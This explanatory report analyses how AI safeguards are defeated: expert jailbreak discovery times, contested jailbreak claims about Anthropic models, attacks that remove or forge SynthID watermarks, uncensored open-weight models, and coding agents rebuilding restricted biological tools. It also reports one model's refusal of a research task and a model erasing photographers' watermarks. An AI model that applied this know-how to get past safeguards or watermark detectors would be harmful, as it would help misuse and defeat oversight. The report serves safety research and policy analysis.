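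The red team also improves with practice. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the attackers developed more sophisticated methods. So if a new model takes the team as long to break as an old one did, its safeguards may be stronger.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In the institute's best-known result, the team needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The UK government called the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

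However, the two times measure different kinds of work. In the first test the team used a publicly known weakness, and in the second it had to invent a new jailbreak. Nobody knows how long the team would have taken to invent one for the first system, so the comparison does not show that finding a new jailbreak had become 40 times harder. It does suggest that copying a known attack was no longer enough, which is an important change for non-experts.

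The institute also does not say whether the same company made both systems. Safeguards differ so much between companies that part of the 40-fold gap could come from a difference in developer rather than the six months between the systems.

| What the team compared | Quicker jailbreak | Slower jailbreak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | About 40 |
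| One model, different requests | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
| Open-weight and closed models | No time given | No time given | About 15 |

Experts need the longest to defeat safeguards against biological misuse because companies have put the most work into preventing it. Some filters cover only that category. Requests with few harmless uses are also easier to block, because blocking them affects fewer legitimate users. Coverage was uneven even within a category, and the institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A headline figure of seven hours is therefore weak evidence about the protection against fraud or harassment.

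The six hours for GPT-5.5 suggest that the gap had narrowed for cyberattacks by 2026. But Davies did not say which other harmful requests took 10 minutes, so the two figures may not be comparable.

The figure for open-weight models comes from the summary of Davies's talk, which describes them as 15 times easier to compromise. That seems true only in comparison with well-defended closed models. In its own report, the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as closed models with weak safeguards.

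### More capable models are not much harder to jailbreak

People once expected jailbreaks to become rarer as models became clever enough to recognise what a user was trying to do. The institute tested this with data from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on that model succeeded.

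A straight-line relationship with capability accounted for just under 10% of the differences in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Davies said that more capable models tended to do slightly better.

The weak link between capability and robustness is more striking because companies with the most capable models can often afford the most safety work. The institute concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. Greater capability can even make safeguards less effective, since a model may decipher a disguised request that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

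### What expert hours mean for non-experts

The institute expects that a novice would need "far longer" than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the one that took seven hours. This is reasonable, but the institute did not test it. Expert hours also can't be converted into novice hours at a fixed rate, because many novices would never succeed however long they tried. AI assistance might shorten the search, but expert times alone cannot show by how much.

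A high discovery cost keeps non-experts out only while the discoverer keeps the jailbreak private. After that, the work of finding it is spread over everyone who uses it:

average cost per user = discovery cost ÷ number of users + cost of using it + cost of keeping it working

If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search works out to about 25 seconds per person, so the other two factors matter much more. The institute's 10-minute test is probably the better guide to how long it takes to use a jailbreak, although the tester was an expert who already knew about the attack.

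People can also teach jailbreaking. The AI Frontiers opinion article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. Such training would let a few skilled people teach many others. It would also leave the members better prepared for when a jailbreak stopped working than if they had only copied it.

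A company that hosts its own model has an advantage over people trying to keep a jailbreak working. OpenAI found that cyber jailbreaks reported for its earlier models did not produce successful exploits when it tested them on GPT-6 Astra. In another test, which used a fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 10.3% of attempts involving severe biological misuse and Astra withstood 98.2%. A non-expert with an old jailbreak would therefore have had little chance against Astra, though an expert might have been able to adapt it.

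Sellers could take over this work for their customers, as exploit kit developers did. If a shared jailbreak lasts about a week, as some forum members complained, an expert who needs seven hours to find a replacement could keep customers supplied by working one day a week. This assumes that each new jailbreak is no harder to find than the last, which may not be true if the company learns from each one. The business would be easy to run if each jailbreak took 10 minutes to find, but it would probably fail if each took several hundred hours. The time experts need therefore affects whether non-experts can buy jailbreaks instead of finding their own.

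Delay can be valuable even if safeguards eventually fail. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious users being able to exploit it. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerable systems or put new rules in place. The buffer eventually ends because models with the same capability become cheaper to build, and some of these later models will have weaker safeguards.

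### The jailbreak withheld in July 2026

The discoverer of a universal jailbreak announced in July 2026 withheld the method. Publishing it would have let anyone who could follow the instructions use it until the developer responded, while selling it quietly might have kept it working for longer. The number of non-experts who benefited could have ranged from none to thousands depending on the discoverer's choice, even though the discovery would have taken the same number of hours.

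No developer or independent tester appears to have confirmed the jailbreak publicly. On 29 July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that tests had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. This does not rule out the jailbreak, because one could cost more than that to find.

Withholding a method for defeating safeguards protects the public but prevents outsiders from checking it. Others can still discover the same weakness, particularly if a skilled team needs only hours, and announcing that the method exists may encourage them to look. Telling the developer privately, for example through a disclosure programme, would at least allow it to fix the weakness first.

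### Whether a public jailbreak led to the June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, so the reasons given for it come from other people's accounts.

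Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood it to be a jailbreak. Anthropic also said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that research findings had prompted the directive, and that the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen them said the research was not meant for offensive use. The Decoder links the directive to a technique in an Amazon report, which Anthropic called an edge case involving only routine defensive work.

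SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak and that it had no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

Accounts of the government's reasons for the order point to the research findings rather than the public claim, even though the timing suggests a connection to the claim. A jailbreak therefore probably did contribute to the order, but probably not the public one. Without the text of the order, nobody outside the government can rule out that the public claim had some influence.

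The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. None of these accounts covers how long the technique took to find or whether a non-expert could have used it.

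The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun work on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. According to SecurityBrief, the scale would take into account how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and the range of tasks it covers. The time experts need to find a jailbreak measures neither, so one that takes a week to find may unlock very little.

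## The dispute over Google's SynthID watermark

In April 2026 a software developer published a tool and claimed it could strip SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, from AI-generated images or add it to other pictures. Google replied that the tool could not systematically remove the watermark. They disagreed partly about what counts as removing a watermark, which depends on how detectors work.

### How a detector recognises a watermark

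Google announced SynthID in August 2023 as a trial for some of its cloud customers (Gowal and Kohli, 2023). *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) later described the version for images. One program, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels of a finished image. Another, the decoder, scores how strongly any image shows the resulting pattern. The mark can also carry a hidden message, which lets Google tell one partner company's images from another's.

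Detection is a statistical test that treats an image as unmarked unless its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of marked images the detector misses but produces more false positives, which are unmarked images identified as marked. Google sets the threshold by scoring collections of marked and unmarked images, and the detector can return no verdict when the score is unclear.

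*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) provides convenient numbers from a different watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal. This hides 256 bits (ones and zeros) in each image, and the detector counts how many match the expected ones. An unmarked image should match about 128 by chance. The study set the threshold at 75%, or 192 bits. If each bit were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation would be:

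√(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8 bits

The threshold would then be eight standard deviations above 128, and fewer than one in a thousand trillion unmarked images would pass it. Gowal and colleagues point out that real bits do not behave like fair coins, so Google measures error rates on actual images instead.

If someone alters a marked image until only 180 bits match, the detector will report no mark, even though an unmarked image would almost never match that many by chance. A person can therefore defeat a detector without erasing the watermark.

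Even a low false-positive rate matters if people check many images. In Google's tests, the version of SynthID it offers to partners recognised 99.98% of marked images after common alterations such as cropping and compression, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table applies these rates to two imaginary collections of a million images.

| | 100,000 images have the mark | 1,000 images have the mark |
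|---|---|---|
| Marked images found | 99,980 | About 1,000 |
| Marked images missed | 20 | Fewer than 1 |
| Unmarked images wrongly flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 99.1% | 50% |

When watermarked images are rare, half of the positive results are wrong. A positive result is more reliable when a fact-checker tests a single suspicious picture, because a picture that already looks fake is more likely to have a watermark.

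Google tested SynthID against 30 kinds of everyday change, and detection fell to 98.06% under the strongest combinations. These tests do not show how often the watermark would survive a deliberate attack. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

### Removed, forged and missing marks

People remove watermarks to pass off AI-generated images as unmarked, and forge them to make genuine photographs look artificial or to blame a company for an image its model never produced. *Reject and Report* (2026) warns that forgery could discredit authentic photographs, which would help people dismiss real evidence against them. Forgery also makes every positive watermark detection less trustworthy, including correct ones.

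Forged marks can be hard to tell from genuine ones that have degraded. In tests on a different watermark, *Reject and Report* found that one existing forgery detector caught at most 24% of one type of forgery. It also flagged at least 96.8% of images whose genuine mark had only been blurred. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a company also keep a record of the images it has generated and accept a mark only if the image matches the record. Storing records of billions of images is expensive, so a company might keep them only for a limited time.

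Many AI-generated images never had a SynthID mark, some because they come from open-weight models or from companies that do not use it. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google also leaves some of its own images unmarked, including logos in flat colours, because the mark would show. For someone who just wants an unmarked fake, choosing another image generator takes far less skill than removing a watermark, so a removal tool would add little. It could still matter to someone who wants to disguise a particular image that already has the mark.

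In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), Ali, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, ran 200 GPT-Image-2 images that people had posted on X through OpenAI's public SynthID checker. It detected the watermark in none of the 145 images posted before 25 April 2026 and in 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. OpenAI seems to have been introducing the watermark that week, so most of the unmarked images probably never had one. A few may have lost it, but the test cannot show how many.

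A positive result can mislead too. Google also marks real photographs edited with its AI tools, although Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) says some edits are too small to mark. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Someone could have used an AI editing feature without the poster knowing, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests at least some of the results were wrong.

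### What the developer claimed and Google denied

The developer, who used a pseudonym, published the code with a written account of the work. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* covered the claim for The Verge on 14 April 2026. According to the developer, the work required no neural networks or inside access to Google's systems. Google spokesperson Myriam Khan responded, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

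The developer conceded that attempts to remove the mark completely had failed. The best result was an image altered enough that the decoder could no longer detect the mark. The developer also praised SynthID's design, and thought its purpose was to make misuse difficult enough that most people would not bother.

These positions are partly compatible. The developer's result resembles the image with 180 matching bits in the example above. Much of the mark is still there, so Google can fairly say that the tool did not remove it. But a person who checks the image will get no warning, which is enough for someone passing off a fake. Google's denial that the tool worked "systematically" is also consistent with it working on some images.

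Khan's quoted statement does not address the claim that the tool could add the mark to other pictures. If true, this would be a more serious problem than removing the mark, because there are easier ways to get an unmarked image, but anyone who wants to use SynthID to discredit a real photograph has to forge the mark.

Weatherbed did not try the tool, but judged that SynthID had not been broken so thoroughly that unskilled people could download something to remove or add the mark. No independent test of the tool appears to be public. The closest evidence is *MarkNull* (2026), an academic paper reporting that advanced attacks defeated SynthID detection in a test on 20 images. This result makes it more plausible that specialists can defeat SynthID, but the paper did not evaluate the developer's code.

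Nothing in the public record shows that an AI model helped the developer. The remark about neural networks describes the method, so a chatbot could still have written some of the code, but neither Weatherbed nor the developer mentions such help in Weatherbed's report. The developer was not a beginner either, since Weatherbed describes the process as technically complex for people who do not write software.

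The case therefore shows that one outsider published a tool, which is not evidence of AI uplift. If the tool did work for other people, they would be using it ready-made, much as exploit kit customers did. There may be a market for such a tool, since members of criminal forums already request and offer watermark removal.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would have to use the official detector. Until October 2026, the public mostly checked for Google's watermark by asking its Gemini chatbot, which could get the answer wrong even when the watermark was intact. In January, The Intercept (2026) used Gemini to check a doctored photograph that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had altered the image, but in a third test it answered that Google's AI had not. In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories,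 that Gemini appeared to mix up results for different files in the same chat.

Google opened its public detection website on 7 October 2026, and Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that the site would soon cover Apple's models too. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, gave Gemini a wholly artificial picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot. Gemini misidentified it as a real photograph to which someone had added the mascot. A tester who relied on Gemini could easily mistake such an error for successful removal of the watermark. *MarkNull* used Gemini's check because Google had not published its detection code, so the paper's result needs repeating on the new website.

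The tester should also choose the images in advance and report every result, since a few successful examples could be the best of hundreds of attempts. The sample should include unaltered marked images, to confirm that the detector finds them, and genuine photographs, to measure false positives. OpenAI's checker flagged none of the 200 genuine photographs in Ali's test, but this only shows that its false-positive rate is probably below 1.83%. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,700 photographs without an error.

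Image quality matters because anyone can defeat a watermark by ruining the picture. Weatherbed's report includes a comparison in which the altered image looks only slightly different, but the developer supplied that comparison. A better test would have people look for visible damage without knowing which images had been through the tool. Gowal and colleagues ran a similar test to check that SynthID was invisible, collecting 10,000 ratings for each watermark they compared.

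The tester would then need to repeat the test whenever Google updates the detector. Google cannot easily change the marks in images that people have already downloaded, but it can update the detector at any time to recognise marks that an attack has damaged. An altered image that evades the detector today could therefore be caught next month, after its owner has posted it. Users of jailbreaks do not face this risk, because they keep a harmful answer even after the company fixes the jailbreak. However, if the weakness is in the mark itself, every image already in circulation will continue to have it.

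Opening a detector to everyone helps independent testers, but it also lets attackers check whether their changes have worked. Gowal and colleagues mention query limits as one defence. OpenAI's checker had such limits, and Ali needed about four days to check 400 images. Honest testers may therefore need special access to run tests large enough to be informative.

### Visible watermarks and ordinary users

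The clearest reports of AI helping ordinary people remove watermarks concern visible ones. In March 2025, users discovered that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, could erase these from photographs, including the complicated stamps of the picture agency Getty Images. *Google's Gemini AI is really good at watermark removal* cites a TechCrunch report that the model did this better than other removal tools. After erasing a watermark, the model added Google's SynthID mark to the picture.

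This is much closer to AI uplift than the April 2026 case because the model did retouching that would otherwise have taken skill or a specialised tool. The comparison with other tools also suggests some marginal uplift. But the reports do not show how often ordinary users succeeded, and at the time Google offered the feature only through a service for developers. The marks also protected photographers' work and were not safeguards on AI-generated content.

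Visible watermarks on AI-generated content have not lasted well either. OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a visible watermark on every video. 404 Media reported that ready-made tools for removing it appeared within days.

In August 2026, Google began letting users switch off its visible watermarks, while SynthID stays in the image (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Users no longer need a bypass to get a Google image without a visible label. Gowal and colleagues had already described visible watermarks as ineffective, given what AI can do. But without them, viewers will often have no hint that an image is artificial unless they think to check it, and that check depends on SynthID.

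### How well SynthID has worked in practice

SynthID has helped expose some widely shared fakes. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes used it to show that a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed was AI-generated. TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the mark had survived screenshots and reposting on Reddit and X. But people had shared the picture widely before Snopes found the mark, as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) noted.

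In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used the SynthID watermark to trace a fake photograph of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools. Full Fact could not have done this a few months earlier, because OpenAI announced its use of SynthID only on 19 May 2026.

These cases show that the mark can survive ordinary sharing. They provide little evidence about deliberate removal, since whoever made the images may not have known about the mark or tried to remove it. Many people who spread fakes probably won't try to remove the mark, so a watermark can be useful even if a skilled person could defeat it.

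Rijo reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by May 2026, up from 10 billion pieces of content a year earlier. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026) concluded that the watermark does not solve AI misinformation, however hard it is to remove. Wider adoption reduces the number of unmarked fakes, but people can still choose a generator that does not use SynthID.

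European law could reduce that choice. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as artificial or altered in a machine-readable format, according to *Reject and Report*. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, attributes this requirement to Article 50 and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. If companies comply by using different watermarks, a detector built for one may not recognise the others. People might then have to try several detectors on the same image, and finding no mark would still not prove that it was real.

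## Open-weight and rebuilt models as a way round restrictions

When one model refuses a request, a person can often take it to another, as one attacker in the Cisco Talos logs did. If the second model has no such safeguard, the person doesn't need a way around it. Open-weight models make switching easier, because anyone can download one, remove its refusals and share the altered copy.

AI might also help people rebuild a tool that its developer has restricted. Some developers of biological AI tools keep their code private, and a coding agent might be able to produce a substitute from a published description.

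### Models that answer without a jailbreak

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a harmless example. The researcher and a molecular biologist asked several models the same question about a laboratory method for preparing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. The biologist gave the answers from Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model 85% each, and Opus 5's answer 75%. The comparison cost $4.59.

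The two scientists used an online service that hosts the models, so they did not alter any models or need special hardware. A single question from specialists is a very small test, but it shows that a refusal achieves little when the request has a legitimate purpose and other models are readily available.

Altered models matter more for openly harmful requests, because a standard open-weight model may also refuse these. Someone who downloads an altered copy does not have to get past those refusals.

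The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users could also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed model. A company might notice someone probing its hosted model, but nobody monitors a private copy. This work takes skill, so most non-experts would benefit only if someone shared the results.

### Why developers cannot repair a downloaded model

A developer can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, but can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer also can't withdraw those copies, and that people can share them. A later version may have better safeguards, but people can keep using the old one.

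People who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) showed that further training could remove most refusals from an open-weight model and from closed models that customers can train. In 2026, refusals barely interfered with AISI's tests of open-weight models' hacking ability. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and inconsistently.

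An altered open-weight model is therefore the closest AI equivalent of an exploit kit. One skilled person removes the refusals, and everyone who downloads the result benefits without learning how. The altered model also keeps working without maintenance, while an exploit kit's customers depended on its author to update it constantly. But a kit carried out the attack itself, whereas a model may only supply instructions or code that the user must then put to use.

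### How common altered models are

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had marked only 16.52% of them as unsuitable for some audiences. They had an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies a total of:

11,598 × 15,461 ≈ 179 million downloads

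The number of people involved must be much smaller than the number of downloads, since one person may download many models and software often downloads them automatically. The average of 15,461 downloads per model is also misleading, because each of the ten most popular models had more than 2.5 million and a typical one probably had far fewer than the average. Many users may have had legitimate reasons, since security teams and biologists also run into refusals.

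*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) summarises an earlier count by Sokhansanj (2025), which found 8,608 altered models. They complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The top 5% of producers made 60% of the models.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* also reports a newer count of 3,471 original repositories (online folders of model files) and 8,164 redistributed copies, more than two for every original. Deleting an original would therefore often leave copies in circulation. The total of 11,635 is nearly the same as the 2025 figure of 11,598, but the two studies counted differently, so this does not show that growth has stopped.

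These counts show that altered models are easy to obtain, but they don't measure how much harm people do with them. The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that altered open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Offenders can see immediately whether an image generator has done what they wanted, but code and laboratory instructions are much harder to check.

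### Hardware and quality

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. They can use a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed, but they still need a way to run it. The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill 550 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A powerful home graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes.

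Smaller models are less capable, but they improve quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported on its *Open-weight models* page in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year.

People can also pay an online service to run a large open-weight model. AISI estimated that a simulated attack of fixed length, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the company running the service can add filters and close accounts, so its customers have less freedom to misuse the model than if they ran it themselves.

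### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers usually express the capability gap between open-weight and closed models as a length of time. They take an open-weight model's test score and find how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

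These figures change every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed after that. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
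| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The gap seems to be larger for hacking than for general ability, but it is harder to tell whether it is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its July estimate suggested open-weight models were catching up. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

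How far open-weight models appear to lag may depend considerably on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on those with public questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. Altered copies could perform even worse, since removing refusals may damage a model's other abilities.

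A lag of several months gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not protect against capabilities that open-weight models already have. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. Researchers ran this test, so it does not show what a novice could achieve. Still, the model wrote browser exploits, which was the scarce skill in the exploit kit trade.

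Defenders can use the same models, as Hugging Face did after its July break-in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can help to stop millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Neither argument settles which side can use a new model without specialist help, which may be the more important question for non-experts.

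### Rebuilding a restricted biological tool

Developers of dual-use biological AI tools may reduce the risk of misuse by controlling who can run them. This approach, called managed access, depends on outsiders being unable to make their own version.

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents could help people get round such safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological tools. Biosecurity specialists initially separated the risk that chatbots might give novices access to dangerous knowledge from the risk that biological tools might extend what experts could do. That division would be less useful if a coding agent could build the biological tools.

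Researchers from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether four coding agents could rebuild selected functions of three tools (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). ProteinMPNN designs protein sequences, and RFdiffusion3 designs protein structures. The third tool, which the researchers left unnamed for commercial reasons, designs molecules, and its code is private.

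Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. It received training data and a description of the tool, which was either the abstract of the published paper or the full text. The agents made three attempts under each condition, for a total of 72. The researchers then compared each rebuilt tool with the original on one main measure:

fidelity = rebuilt tool's score ÷ original tool's score × 100%

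The table gives the average fidelity when agents had the full paper. The costs are averages for all attempts and include both the AI model and the graphics processor.

| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private molecular design tool | 100.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.9% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 109.5% | 90.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% | $19.22 |
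| RFdiffusion3 | 22.8% | 99.6% (not a real rebuild) | 0% | 18.2% | $31.24 |

The agents did well on the two simpler tools, but a score above 100% does not mean they improved on the original, because they concentrated on one measure and the original developers had less reason to do so. For the private tool, that measure was whether the molecules were chemically valid, and nearly all of them were. It did not test whether the molecules would have any useful biological effect.

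No agent clearly rebuilt the chosen function of RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well only because it returned known protein structures instead of building a model to design new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts produced an unnaturally narrow range of structures. However, the original training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours, so more compute might have helped.

Publishing less detail gave limited protection. Agents that rebuilt ProteinMPNN averaged 84.5% fidelity with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. Having the full paper made no clear difference for the other tools. Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN from their training, since its code has been public for years. An AI judge found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the private tool.

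The human operators supplied much of the skill. They obtained the data that the original developers had used, set up the computer, defined the task and gave the agents a way to measure their progress. Someone working alone would have to find suitable data and recognise whether the finished tool worked. No novices took part, so the test measured what agents can do after experts have done this setup, not how much they help non-experts.

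Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that coding agents lower the barriers to rebuilding such tools. They point out that retraining AlphaFold2, a program for predicting protein structures, took dozens of academics. The results make their conclusion plausible for simple tools, especially since each attempt costs tens of dollars, but offer much weaker support for it when the tool is complex or the operator is untrained.

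The researchers also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused. This had little effect on the overall result, because four other leading models attempted the work and two of them, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, are open-weight. A company's refusal to help with rebuilding therefore has limited value while comparable models will do it.

AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (Muthupandiyan et al., 2026) warns that rebuilding tools from public information could undermine safeguards against their misuse. Its test suggests that keeping code private is not enough to protect a simple tool whose training data is available. The paper therefore recommends further work on controlling access to sensitive data. The agents in the test did not have to find the data themselves.

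### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can also filter certain dangerous material out of a model's training data, so that the model lacks that knowledge even if someone removes its refusals. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls this one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, and notes that developers have sometimes used it to justify releasing weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also considers releasing models in stages and training them to resist tampering.

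Early results for language models were encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the training data without reducing the models' general abilities. The models then resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text).

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) had less success with biological models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, particularly those from viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their performance on other proteins. Strict filtering worked better in larger models.

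But the researchers restored the lost performance by training the models further on relevant data. Even for the largest models, this took only about $80 of computing. The result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* partly because specialised biological models are smaller than leading language models, and so cheaper to retrain. The cost of restoring performance rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in larger models.

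The $80 does not cover getting the missing data or learning to train a protein model. Those requirements would stop many non-experts working alone, and Maiwald and colleagues did not test whether a coding agent could help them. The same requirements would stop far fewer non-experts if a skilled person restored a model's missing abilities and shared the weights, as people already do with models whose refusals they have removed.

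## What laboratories should measure

Maiwald and colleagues did not test whether a coding agent could help a non-expert undo their data filtering, and the tests that AI companies publish mostly don't measure how much AI helps non-experts get past safeguards either. Companies report how well their safeguards resist professional red teams and automated attackers. They also report how much their models could help novices with dangerous work, usually tested with the safeguards switched off.

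### What companies publish now

Large developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 is only for vetted users and has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this division for the versions it released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

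Non-experts did take part in some of the September tests, joining experts on panels that explored how far the model could help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree. But participants generally used an early version without safeguards. That makes sense for measuring the model's knowledge, because refusals would hide some of it. Testing that version provides no evidence about whether the same people could have got past the refusals and filters in the public one.

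For hacking, Anthropic tested the safeguards themselves, but the attacker was an AI model that did not refuse requests and played the role of a human red teamer. It could call the target model up to 400 times, was told when the filters had blocked it, and could go back to try something else. An automatic check then determined whether it had achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

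Anthropic also hired outside specialists. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible failures, but Anthropic concluded that the testers had obtained those results with requests its policy allows.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company, new rounds of automated attacks, and checks that old jailbreaks no longer work. It does not mention tests with non-experts.

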